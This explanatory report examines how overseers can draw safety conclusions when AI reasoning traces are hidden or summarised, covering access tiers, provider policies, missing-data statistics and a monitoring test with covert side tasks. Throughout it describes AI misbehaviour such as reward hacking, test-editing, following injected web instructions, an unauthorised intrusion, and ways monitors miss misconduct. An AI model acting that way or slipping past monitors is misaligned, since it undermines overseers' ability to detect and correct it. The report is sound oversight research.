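# Drawing Safety Conclusions from Partly Visible AI Reasoning

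## What reasoning traces are and who can read them

Leading AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Safety teams search it for signs that a model has cheated on a test, ignored an instruction or entered a computer system without permission. Developers often hide the trace, replace it with a summary, or show it for some models and not for others. An overseer, meaning anyone who has to draw a safety conclusion about a model (a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator, a customer, a regulator), therefore tends to work from a partial record. The overseer has to decide what the visible part supports concluding about the whole record.

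### Models, agents and runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in text before giving the answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons the paths that fail. OpenAI states in the developer guide to its reasoning models that this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

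An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it finishes the task or gives up. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it can contain many pieces of reasoning with actions in between. The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model generated it. A run is visible if the overseer can read its raw trace, and hidden otherwise. Even when a run is hidden, the overseer often has the list of actions, the tool results and the final output.

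A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads runs and flags suspicious ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. When a monitor flags a run, the operator can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the run for closer review.

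### Why overseers read traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading traces. It is a position paper by researchers from several competing laboratories, the UK AI Security Institute and safety organisations. Its argument starts from the way developers train reasoning models, which mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the trace only through its contribution to that answer. The trace may therefore contain things that training would have penalised in the answer, such as a plan to misbehave. The older practice of prompting an ordinary model to think aloud is different, because that text comes under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes.

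Korbak and colleagues then give two reasons to expect the relevant reasoning to appear in the text. The first, necessity, comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. As a transformer computes each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through a token the model has written. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which works as a kind of scratch memory. If the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, take long planning, some of that planning has to appear in the trace. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This reason is weaker because a change in training could remove the habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear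 how much each reason accounts for the success of monitoring so far.

Reading traces has exposed problems in models' behaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their scoring have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and agents that followed instructions planted on a web page have written that they were transferring money because the website told them to. Traces also expose faulty tests, such as those where a model has memorised the answer or recognises that it is being evaluated. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the trace did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

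The stakes rose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's judgement that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system in a hypothetical case, so its view deserves some discount. The argument from necessity has also weakened since 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the set of tasks the model can complete with no trace had greatly expanded.

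### Four tiers of access

"Seeing the reasoning" can mean several things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four tiers of access, ordered by how close they are to the model's actual computation.

- Tier I is the internal computation: the activations, which are the numbers the network calculates at each layer, and the causal pathways through them. Researchers read these with statistical probes, or alter them and watch what changes.
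- Tier II is the raw trace.
- Tier III is a processed trace, which a provider has summarised, filtered or compressed and released in place of the original.
- Tier IV is the explanation that a user finally sees in an interface or a report.

Each step down the tiers can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation for users may change the reasoning further to make it clearer, comply with policy or persuade. Li and colleagues ran experiments only at Tiers I and II, so this is a reasoned expectation for the lower tiers, though other researchers have measured what summaries lose.

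Some useful information doesn't depend on the tier. OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a model used on each call, whether or not any of the text is readable, so an overseer can know that a hidden trace ran to 20,000 tokens.

### Who can read what

Most outsiders reach these models through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a developer's servers. Google's *Gemini thinking* sets out the rules for Google's models, as the Anthropic and OpenAI pages do for theirs, and the three policies have become more similar.

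| Developer | Reasoning text returned by default | Reasoning text available on request | Form in which the full reasoning leaves the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None on newer models; a summary on older ones | Summary | Encrypted copy |
| OpenAI | None | Summary, in some cases only after the customer's organisation verifies its identity | Encrypted copy, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
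| Google | None | Summary | Encrypted representation |

An ordinary customer of any of the three companies gets Tier III at best, and has to ask for it. Anthropic's default has become more restrictive over time. Of the 19 Claude models in its documentation, the five oldest return a summary unless the customer opts out, and the other 14, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the customer opts in. No setting returns the raw trace. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave outsiders the full trace, which is why OpenAI used it as a comparison.

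A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries, and the model doing the reasoning never sees them. When Anthropic's safety systems redact some of the reasoning, the customer receives encrypted data instead of a summary. A customer who tries to get around these limits by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal, which the system labels "reasoning_extraction".

When working as agents, several recent Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. With summaries switched on, these notes arrive in the same form as summarised reasoning. The customer cannot tell the two apart, so a passage that looks like Tier III may be a note the model wrote for that person to read.

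What a reader sees also depends on how they access the model. According to Google Cloud's *Pensando*, a Portuguese-language page that covers the Gemini 4 models, reasoning summaries are on by default in the company's web console, but a programmer calling a text model gets them only by setting a parameter. The page also says that the model may answer some requests without reasoning, so a missing trace can mean either that the provider hid it or that the model never produced one.

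The blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) points out that ChatGPT users see only summaries, while the API sends programmers the full trace in encrypted form. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the customer's software sends the encrypted trace back with the next request, and the developer's server decrypts it. A company that runs agents on such a service may therefore store thousands of complete raw traces that it can't read.

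Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, read its raw trace and record its activations, which gives them both Tier I and Tier II. OpenAI hides the raw traces of its main models but has also released two open-weight ones. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company put no direct training pressure on these two models' traces, in the hope that others would build monitors and study them. Outsiders researching raw traces usually end up using open-weight models, as Li and colleagues did, and have to argue separately that their findings apply to models whose traces are hidden.

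Developers can read the raw traces of their own models, and a few outside evaluators have done so under negotiated terms.

### The reasons for hiding

Preventing copying by competitors is the oldest stated reason for hiding reasoning, and probably the strongest commercially. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models training on its work, and called the decision a big step backwards for people who need to know how a model handled their prompts. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. OpenAI's servers still discard a customer's stored reasoning when the customer moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account, which the company describes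 as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic gives a vaguer reason, "preventing misuse".

Traces can also contain harmful content. Davies and Bearman note that a model may work through dangerous information in its trace and then leave it out of the answer. The gpt-oss model card warns that these models' traces can contain invented claims and language that departs from OpenAI's safety policies, because OpenAI did not restrict what the models write there. It says developers should filter or summarise the traces before showing them to users.

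Experiments support the case for privacy. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models as personal assistants and found that their traces often contained sensitive user data. When the models were allowed to reason at greater length, their answers became more cautious but their traces leaked more. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends this to protected records about third parties. Across four model families, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the trace. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but its total exposure was 65% when traces were included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

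Speed plays a part too. Anthropic gives a faster start to the visible answer as the main benefit of leaving the summary out.

There is also a safety argument for keeping traces from the public. If users could read them, developers would be under pressure to train them to look respectable, which would make them less useful to a monitor. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing traces to users. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, goes a little further and refrains from recommending public disclosure. The forum's members have a commercial interest in keeping traces private, but the mechanism the brief relies on is plausible.

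Most of these reasons weigh much more heavily against publishing traces than against letting a vetted auditor read them under contract. This is why Davies and Bearman call for access only for qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Privacy concerns are harder to set aside, because a vetted auditor could still see private information such as a user's medical details.

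### What an overseer may want to know

Overseers ask different questions about the same set of runs, and an example with invented numbers helps distinguish these questions. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 programming tasks, and the overseer can read the raw traces of 400 runs. The overseer reads these carefully and finds misconduct, here cheating on the task's tests, in 12 of them. A monitor flagged 9 of those 12 runs and 20 of the other 388.

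A safety team that receives an alert, or a customer whose files have disappeared, wants to know whether that particular run contained misconduct. Among runs with visible reasoning, 9 of the monitor's 29 flags correctly identified cheating, a little under a third. That rate does not apply to runs with hidden reasoning, because the monitor can see only the actions.

Misconduct appears in 12 of the 400 visible runs, or 3%. The rate across all 1,000 runs may be different, because the count does not cover the 600 hidden runs.

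Hidden runs can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model's runs are all visible, and 40 of its 1,000 contain cheating. Its 4% rate looks worse than the 3% rate in the first model's visible runs. But if the first model also cheated in 5% of its 600 hidden runs, that adds 30 cases to the 12 visible ones, for a total of 42 in 1,000, which is worse than the second model's 40. This problem comes up whenever someone compares models whose developers have different display policies, or an older Claude model with a newer one at default settings.

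Two rates measure how well the monitor works. Its catch rate is the share of runs with misconduct that it flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of runs without misconduct that it flags, here 20 of 388, or about 5%. Calculating either rate requires knowing which runs contained misconduct, and the overseer knows this only for runs that someone has checked.

How much an overseer loses when a trace is hidden also depends on how the misconduct is defined. Some kinds are defined by actions, such as opening a forbidden file, and the system's logs can show whether the action happened. The trace may make such misconduct much easier to detect, but if it is missing, an investigator can put more work into the logs. Researchers rely on being able to check behaviour without the trace when they test monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning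 conference, includes "outcome-property" evaluations among its three types. The essay *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open …* explains that in these evaluations the output alone shows whether the bad behaviour occurred, and the test is whether the trace reports it. In one such set-up, the model receives a harmless main task and a secret malicious one, and the experimenters check whether the malicious task succeeded. The essay adds that clean cases are hard to find, because judging behaviour from outputs often requires rules of thumb that mislabel some runs.

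Other properties are defined by the reasoning. An agent that reports that a failed test passed may have lied or may have misread the log. A model that gives a wrong answer on a test of dangerous knowledge may not have known the answer or may have withheld it. In each example, the action is the same under both explanations. Korbak and colleagues value traces partly because they can reveal a model's goals before it has done anything wrong, when there is no action for an investigator to find. The leaks of personal data are an even clearer case because they happen in the trace itself. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, one of the models in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, rarely leaked anything in its final answers, but half of its replies exposed protected records when the traces were included.

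For properties of this second kind, hiding the trace also hides the outcome, and more work on the logs may never recover it. Logs from the same run can provide all the evidence needed for one question and none for another. Here they show that the agent opened the file, but not whether it knew the file was off limits. Reading the raw trace would help answer that second question but would not settle it, because a trace can omit or misstate what drove the model's behaviour.

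## Why traces are missing and when that biases a conclusion

If hiding is unrelated to misconduct, the misconduct rate an overseer finds in the visible runs will be roughly right for all runs. If runs with misconduct are more likely to be hidden, that rate will be too low, and reading more visible runs will not correct it. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for surveys and medical trials in which people skip questions or drop out. Their theory applies to reasoning traces with little change.

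### Rubin's three mechanisms

Three quantities describe each run. D is 1 if the run contains misconduct and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the overseer can read the raw trace and 0 otherwise. X is everything the overseer has recorded for every run, such as the model, the customer, the type of task, the tool calls and the number of reasoning tokens. R depends on the reader as well as the run. Under the access rules that Davies and Bearman propose, R could be 1 for an accredited evaluator and 0 for a customer looking at the same run.

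Assume for now that the overseer can determine D by carefully reading the raw trace, and in no other way. The overseer then knows D for the visible runs but not for the hidden ones. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the reasons for such gaps. The resulting theory sorts missing data into three categories according to what the probability of seeing a trace, P(R = 1 | D, X), depends on.

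Traces are missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | D, X) = P(R = 1). Every run then has the same chance of being hidden, which is van Buuren's definition in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. A developer could achieve this by choosing runs at random and giving an evaluator their raw traces. The misconduct rate among the visible runs would then differ from the rate among all runs only by chance.

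Traces are missing at random if P(R = 1 | D, X) = P(R = 1 | X). The name is misleading because visibility can still depend heavily on X. A developer might show traces only to some customers, or for programming tasks but not for biology. In a post on a personal blog, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reported that customers needed an enterprise agreement to get Claude's full reasoning. Large companies probably give agents different work than hobbyists do, so a rate from their runs could be misleading about users as a whole. But if only the contract affects visibility, the visible runs from customers with the same contract are still a fair sample of those customers' runs.

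Traces are missing not at random if P(R = 1 | D, X) changes with D even among runs with the same X. A filter that redacts traces based on their content can have this effect, and at least one has been in commercial use. According to *Thinking encryption*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic's safety systems occasionally flagged the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and encrypted some or all of the flagged block. Outsiders could otherwise see the model's full trace, so the gaps were in passages the filter had flagged. AWS says Claude 4 models do not produce these redacted blocks.

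The category depends on the question as well as the filter. If D is planning a cyberattack, a filter for dangerous content probably hides the runs the overseer is looking for. If D is editing a test so that bad code passes, the same filter may be unrelated to D, and the missing traces may cause little bias.

Rubin proved that likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore the process that hid the data if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the hiding process are distinct from those of the data. The second condition means that the amount of hiding carries no information about the amount of misconduct. A developer that hides more traces when its model misbehaves more would break this condition. A simple average over the visible runs generally needs the stronger assumption that the data are missing completely at random.

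The equation for missing at random is also a little stricter than Rubin's original condition. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, stress that the original condition is not, in general, a statement about conditional independence. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, use the independence version because researchers can more easily judge whether it is reasonable. They think scientific knowledge rarely supports the original condition without also supporting theirs.

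### The levels at which selection acts

Selection, meaning any process that determines which traces an overseer reads, can remove a whole model from view or a single sentence.

Outside researchers who rely on open-weight models leave all other models unexamined. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model internally settles on an answer with when its trace reaches one, and found that the two often differ. All nine models in the study were open-weight and fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. *Mind the GAP* (2026) introduced a warning signal for agents that name a risk in their reasoning but still make the forbidden tool call. The signal works only on models that expose their traces.

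Selection bias is particularly hard to correct when every run of a model is hidden. The recovery methods that Mohan and Pearl describe generally require some visible cases for every combination of recorded characteristics, because otherwise the hidden values could be anything. Any estimate for a fully hidden model therefore has to rely on data from other models.

Some individual calls have no trace because the model did no reasoning. This can happen with Google's models, and Anthropic lets its recent models skip reasoning on simple requests. When a customer forces a tool call, on models that allow it, the response starts with that call and contains no reasoning. Changing the reasoning setting partway through a turn also silently turns reasoning off for that request. An overseer who assumed that these calls had hidden reasoning would overestimate how much reasoning is hidden.

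Other calls involve reasoning but return nothing readable. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained of empty summaries. Someone replied that occasional empty summaries are expected, particularly when the request includes tools. The thread is about summaries, not raw traces, but the pattern matters because requests with tools usually come from agents, whose runs a safety team most needs to read. The overseer at least knows which requests included tools and can account for the pattern.

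When a small share of calls lack readable reasoning, a large share of runs can be incomplete. Suppose each call has an independent 2% chance of returning no readable reasoning, and the overseer counts a run as visible only if every call is readable. About 90% of five-call runs would be visible, but only 36% of fifty-call runs. Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, so the visible runs would tend to understate misconduct even though the gaps occur at random. The overseer could correct for this by comparing runs of the same length.

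Within a trace, the missing passages may be the ones that matter most. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) gives an unusually full account of such losses, in an experiment on groups of agents that explained their decisions to one another. The experimenters sampled each action separately from the agent's written answer, so an agent could argue for one action and take another. When agents could see each other's explanations, the experimenters discarded the explanation for this reason in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents. They replaced it with a new one written to fit the action in 11.0% of decisions and left it blank in 16.2%. Anyone who read only the remaining explanations would find them consistent with the actions, because the experimenters had removed those that were not. The paper cautions that its data cannot show what fully consistent explanations would have done.

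Publication adds another round of selection. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of harmful content in traces and answers, chose its printed examples from high-severity cases. The researchers checked by hand that each example fitted its assigned type of failure, then removed details such as materials, procedures and evasion strategies. That is reasonable for their stated purpose of illustrating how failures happen. The excerpts show that a failure can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

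Finally, a trace can be fully available and still go unread. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used a language model to help screen 25,999 records and then examined 155 complete responses, or 0.6%. An automatic rule had marked 119 of these as positive, and the other 36 were negative controls. The researchers drew some of the positives by stratified random sampling and picked others because they looked difficult. They state that the exercise does not estimate how common errors are or certify the unread records. For an overseer, an unread trace has R = 0, just as an encrypted one does, but the overseer chose which traces to read and can record the rule used to choose them.

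### A running example

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs, and the overseer can read the raw traces of 6,000. Of those, 60 contain misconduct, which gives a naive misconduct rate of 1%. The table shows two ways of filling in the 4,000 hidden runs.

| | Visible runs | Hidden runs if the overall rate is 1% | Hidden runs if the overall rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct (D = 1) | 60 | 40 | 440 |
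| No misconduct (D = 0) | 5,940 | 3,960 | 3,560 |
| All runs | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If the traces are missing completely at random, the hidden runs should resemble the visible ones, and the agent misbehaved in about 100 runs. But the overseer would see the same 6,000 traces if the agent had misbehaved in 500 runs and a filter had hidden the traces of about 88% of those runs and about 37% of the other 9,500. The visible traces would then come from 60 runs with misconduct and 5,940 without.

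More data would make the overseer more confident without bringing the estimate closer to the truth. With 6,000 visible runs, the usual 95% confidence interval around the naive rate runs from about 0.75% to 1.25%. With a thousand times as many runs and the same filter, it would shrink to between 0.99% and 1.01%, still far below the true rate of 5%.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that explains why. The error of a simple average is the product of three terms:

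error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between D and R, f is the share of runs that are visible, and σ is the standard deviation of D. In the 5% world, ρ is about −0.22, the middle term is 0.82 and σ is 0.22, so their product, the error, is about −4 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of runs. The overseer cannot calculate ρ without knowing D for the hidden runs.

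### Why visible data cannot settle the question

In the 5% world, 60% of runs are visible, 1% of visible runs contain misconduct, and 11% of hidden runs do. The overseer can check the first two figures but not the third. If the third were 1% instead, the traces would be missing at random, and what the overseer has observed would be just as likely. Any number of hidden cases of misconduct from 0 to 4,000 fits the visible data equally well, and this is the starting point for calculating bounds.

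Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in general in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They take any fitted model in which data are missing not at random and split it into a part that describes the observed values and a part that predicts the unobserved values from them. They then replace the second part with the prediction that would follow if the data were missing at random. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well as the old one but usually makes different predictions about the unobserved data. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that statistical tests for data missing not at random are valid only if the specific alternative model each test assumes is true, and the observed data cannot confirm that model.

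An overseer can use information recorded for every run to test whether traces are missing completely at random. Suppose a monitor that reads only actions flags 327 of the 6,000 visible runs (5.5%) and 398 of the 4,000 hidden ones (10%). Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the overseer can reject that hypothesis.

The traces could still be missing at random, for example if the developer withholds them from runs with suspicious actions regardless of what the traces contain. If the monitor flagged 30 of the 60 visible cases of misconduct, then 30 of the 327 flagged visible runs and 30 of the 5,673 unflagged ones contain misconduct. Applying these two rates to the hidden runs, a simple form of reweighting, gives about 56 hidden cases and an overall rate of 1.2%. The calculation is correct if the developer hides runs only because of their actions, but the same numbers also fit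 the 5% world.

Mohan and Pearl show that if only one variable has gaps, as D does here, no data can refute the assumption that it is missing at random, but if two or more variables have gaps, the assumption has some testable consequences. For example, if customers review only some runs for damage to their files, the review results are also incomplete. If both D and the review results are missing at random given X, then among visible runs with the same X, misconduct should be equally common whether or not a customer did a review. A clear difference would refute the assumption and suggest that misconduct, or something connected with it, affects which runs customers review.

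Passing this test would not verify the assumption. The overseer's main worry is that misconduct directly affects whether its own trace is visible, and Mohan and Pearl prove that this dependency is untestable. The overseer needs evidence from outside the visible runs, such as the rule the developer's filter follows or a random sample of hidden traces that someone is allowed to open.

### What a causal graph adds

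Mohan and Pearl set out the assumptions about missing data as a graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and one variable, R, records whether a value is missing. They give three example graphs for a school survey of age, gender and obesity. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow points to R. If teenagers refuse to give their weight, an arrow runs from age to R. If obese students are too embarrassed to give theirs, an arrow runs from obesity to R. Three graphs for reasoning traces have the same structures.

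| Graph | Mechanism | What the visible runs can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| X → D, with no arrow to R | Missing completely at random | The overall misconduct rate |
| D ← X → R | Missing at random | The misconduct rate for each value of X |
| X → D → R | Missing not at random | Neither, without further information |

A graph also shows when analyzing only the visible runs can create an association absent from the full set. This can happen when two separate causes affect visibility, as in D → R ← S. Statisticians call R a collider here because two arrows meet at it.

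Take another invented set of 1,000 runs, and let S be 1 for the half that involve personal data. In each half, 10% of runs contain misconduct. The developer's filter leaves 90% of traces readable when a run has neither misconduct nor personal data, and 20% otherwise. The overseer can then read traces from 100 runs with personal data, of which 10 (10%) contain misconduct, and 415 without, of which 10 (2.4%) do. Handling personal data appears to make the agent about four times as likely to misbehave, although the two are unrelated across all 1,000 runs.

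This result comes from the runs without personal data, where the filter hid 80% of runs with misconduct but only 10% of the rest. Among runs with personal data, it hid 80% whether or not they involved misconduct, so the misconduct rate among visible runs stayed at 10%. If visibility had depended only on personal data, the visible rate would have been correct in both groups.

Even when traces are missing not at random, an analyst can sometimes recover an answer if the graph has the right structure. Mohan and Pearl give an example in which people with certain incomes hide them, but a record of everyone's work experience makes it possible to work out the true distribution of incomes. In the running example, the action monitor's flag can serve the same purpose as work experience. Suppose misconduct affects both the flag and the visibility of the trace, and there is no other connection between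 the two. The monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate are then the same in visible and hidden runs, so both can be calculated from the visible runs. The catch rate is 30 of 60, or 50%, and the false-alarm rate is 297 of 5,940, or 5%.

Across all 10,000 runs, the monitor flagged 725, or 7.25%. If p is the overall misconduct rate, then 0.50p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.0725, which gives p = 5%. Assuming that the developer hides runs because of the actions in them gave 1.2% from the same counts. The two assumptions differ only in whether the arrow to R starts at the monitor's flag or at the misconduct.

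*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) calls this type of measurement a "shadow variable", meaning that it is available for every case and is unrelated to visibility once the outcome and other recorded facts are known. The second condition is a strong assumption for an action monitor. It fails if the developer's filter also responds to actions, or if misconduct is subtler in hidden runs than in visible ones and the monitor catches less of it. The monitor must also flag misconduct at a different rate from ordinary behaviour, since otherwise its flags carry no information about D.

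### Published applications to AI

No published work appears to apply missing-data theory to reasoning traces that a developer has hidden from an overseer. The work on shadow variables instead uses the output of language models to repair gaps in data about people. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* calculates bounds for missing outcomes, but not for missing traces. In its test of anchoring, the pull of an initial suggestion, Claude Fable 5 returned 40 and 34 empty responses in two groups of 200, so the effect could lie between −8.5 and +28.5 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which had only three missing outcomes, the range was +20.0 to +21.5.

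The closest published work is Pan and Pan (2026), *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They studied researchers' habit of measuring faithfulness only on questions that a model answers correctly. Those researchers select cases by correctness rather than by who can read the trace, but the mathematics is the same. If A is the property of interest and C marks the cases that the researcher keeps, the average of A among the kept cases differs from the average among all cases by Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1), where Cov is the covariance. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumptions. With D and R in place of A and C, the 5% world gives −0.024 / 0.6, the same error of −4 points.

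Pan and Pan tested models on arithmetic problems made of several dependent steps. They gave each model the original problem and a version with one intermediate value changed, and a program calculated the correct answer to both. A model passed if it answered the changed version correctly. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. The other three models that made errors on the original problems had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smallest could be due to chance. These figures count missing answers as failures. When Pan and Pan excluded missing answers, all four gaps became smaller but stayed positive.

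They could measure the bias directly because they knew the result for every problem, including those a correctness filter would have dropped. An overseer facing hidden traces lacks that information, and usually only the developer could supply it. Correct answers tended to come from problems with fewer steps, where models also passed more often, but reweighting the GLM-5.3 results by the number of steps removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. Adjusting for recorded characteristics alone may therefore leave most of the bias in place.

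## What is lost when a summary replaces the trace

An overseer who can't read a raw trace may still get a summary of it. The run counts as hidden, but the summary is some evidence about the reasoning, so the overseer has a possibly wrong value instead of a missing one. Statisticians call this measurement error, or misclassification when the value is a yes or no, as D is. It also occurs when researchers ask people whether they smoke instead of testing their blood. An overseer who knows how often summaries mislead in each direction can correct the misconduct rate with simple algebra, but outsiders rarely know these error rates.

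### How a summary is made

A second model condenses the reasoning model's trace, following the provider's instructions. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" and can reach the customer as they are produced. The summarizer therefore has to condense early passages before the reasoning is finished. A remark may look unimportant when it is summarized if it matters only because of what the agent does an hour later.

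Providers can change the summarizer's instructions. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation warned that summarization behaviour was subject to change, and AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026) gives the same warning about the summarizer's prompt. OpenAI has already made such a change. A reply on the company's behalf in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* said that OpenAI had introduced an improved summary pipeline for GPT-5 models and planned to extend it to o3.

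Summaries also differ between models from the same company. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, while Claude Mythos Preview's summaries are condensed from the first token. An admission in the opening lines of the reasoning was therefore probably more likely to appear in the summary on the older models. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, the company's computer-use model supports a "concise" summarizer and o4-mini a "detailed" one.

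### Two kinds of error

Suppose an agent writes in its trace: "The test expects 42. I could just return 42. That isn't really what they asked for, but I'm not sure the proper fix works, so I'll do that for now." A summary might read: "Working out how to make the function return the expected value." This summary is true, but it contains nothing a monitor would flag. The agent's admission that returning 42 isn't really what was asked for takes up one sentence of what may be a 20,000-token trace, so a summary of the main ideas would probably omit it.

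Omissions like this one lower the monitor's catch rate. Its false-alarm rate can rise when a summary adds something or drops a hedge. For example, if an agent wrote that a test had "probably" passed and the summary leaves out "probably", an honest misreading of a log may look like a lie. Li and colleagues warn that summaries can overstate coherence, which can lead to either error because a tidier account may hide a bad reason or suggest a deliberate plan that never existed.

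*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) measures both kinds of error in summaries that a model uses to continue its own work. Recall is the share of items in the original reasoning that the summary retains. The bad-item rate covers items that are absent from the original or contradict a value recorded there. The paper also counts summaries that a token limit cut off. An overseer could use these measures but would need to measure recall separately for admissions of misconduct, because a summary that keeps 19 of 20 items has 95% recall even if the missing item is an admission.

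*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries that commercial providers display. The comparison does not show whether the summaries leave out admissions the model makes in passing.

Research on ordinary documents suggests caution about AI summarizers in general. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries beat those of five models on faithfulness to the source in an average of 68% of pairwise comparisons. When the models listed the main claims and supporting evidence before summarizing, the figure fell only to 65%.

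### METR's monitoring test

In January 2026, METR tested how much reasoning text helps a monitor, using raw traces for one agent and summaries for another. Each agent had an ordinary main task and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. The 6 main tasks included looking up an election result on Wikipedia and completing a machine-learning exercise. The 9 side tasks included counting the odd numbers in a list and installing a software package with a known vulnerability.

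The monitor received the main task and a transcript of the run, but not the instructions for the side task. It estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only a main task. METR then calculated how often each monitor flagged runs where the agent had completed the side task, and averaged these rates across monitors.

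| Agent | Reasoning shown to the monitor | Catch rate without reasoning | Catch rate with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Raw trace | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

METR's post first reported a rise from 39% to 92% for GPT-5, then one from 30% to 88%. In July 2026, METR corrected the rates to 52% and 80%, a gain of 28 percentage points, but did not update the post's opening, which still gives the gain as "over 50 percentage points."

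The test was not designed to measure how much detection is lost by summarizing, so the difference between 28 and 6 points may have other causes. The two agents are different models, and GPT-5 may reveal more in its reasoning than Claude does. METR also points out that monitors already caught Claude often without any reasoning, which left less room for improvement. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because raw traces also removed a larger share of the misses. Without reasoning, monitors missed 48% of GPT-5 runs, and raw traces cut that by 28 points, or 58%. They missed 28% of Claude runs, and summaries cut that by 6 points, or 21%. Still, the Claude runs that monitors missed may have been the hardest to catch with any kind of text.

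The two rates for each agent also come from different sets of runs. When reasoning was visible, METR could use only some of its main tasks, because the others were not public and it could not send them to a service that retained data. It also left out transcripts that were too long for a particular monitor, which happened most often when they included reasoning. The averages for the two agents may not cover the same monitors either, because OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible traces.

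The thresholds add noise because only about 6 of the 120 innocent runs determine where a 5% threshold falls. For the worst-affected pairs of agent and monitor, the confidence interval was about 50 points wide. Averaging across monitors reduces this noise, but a gain of 6 points could still be largely chance. The result also may not apply to newer models whose summaries are condensed throughout, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's summaries began with a few detailed lines.

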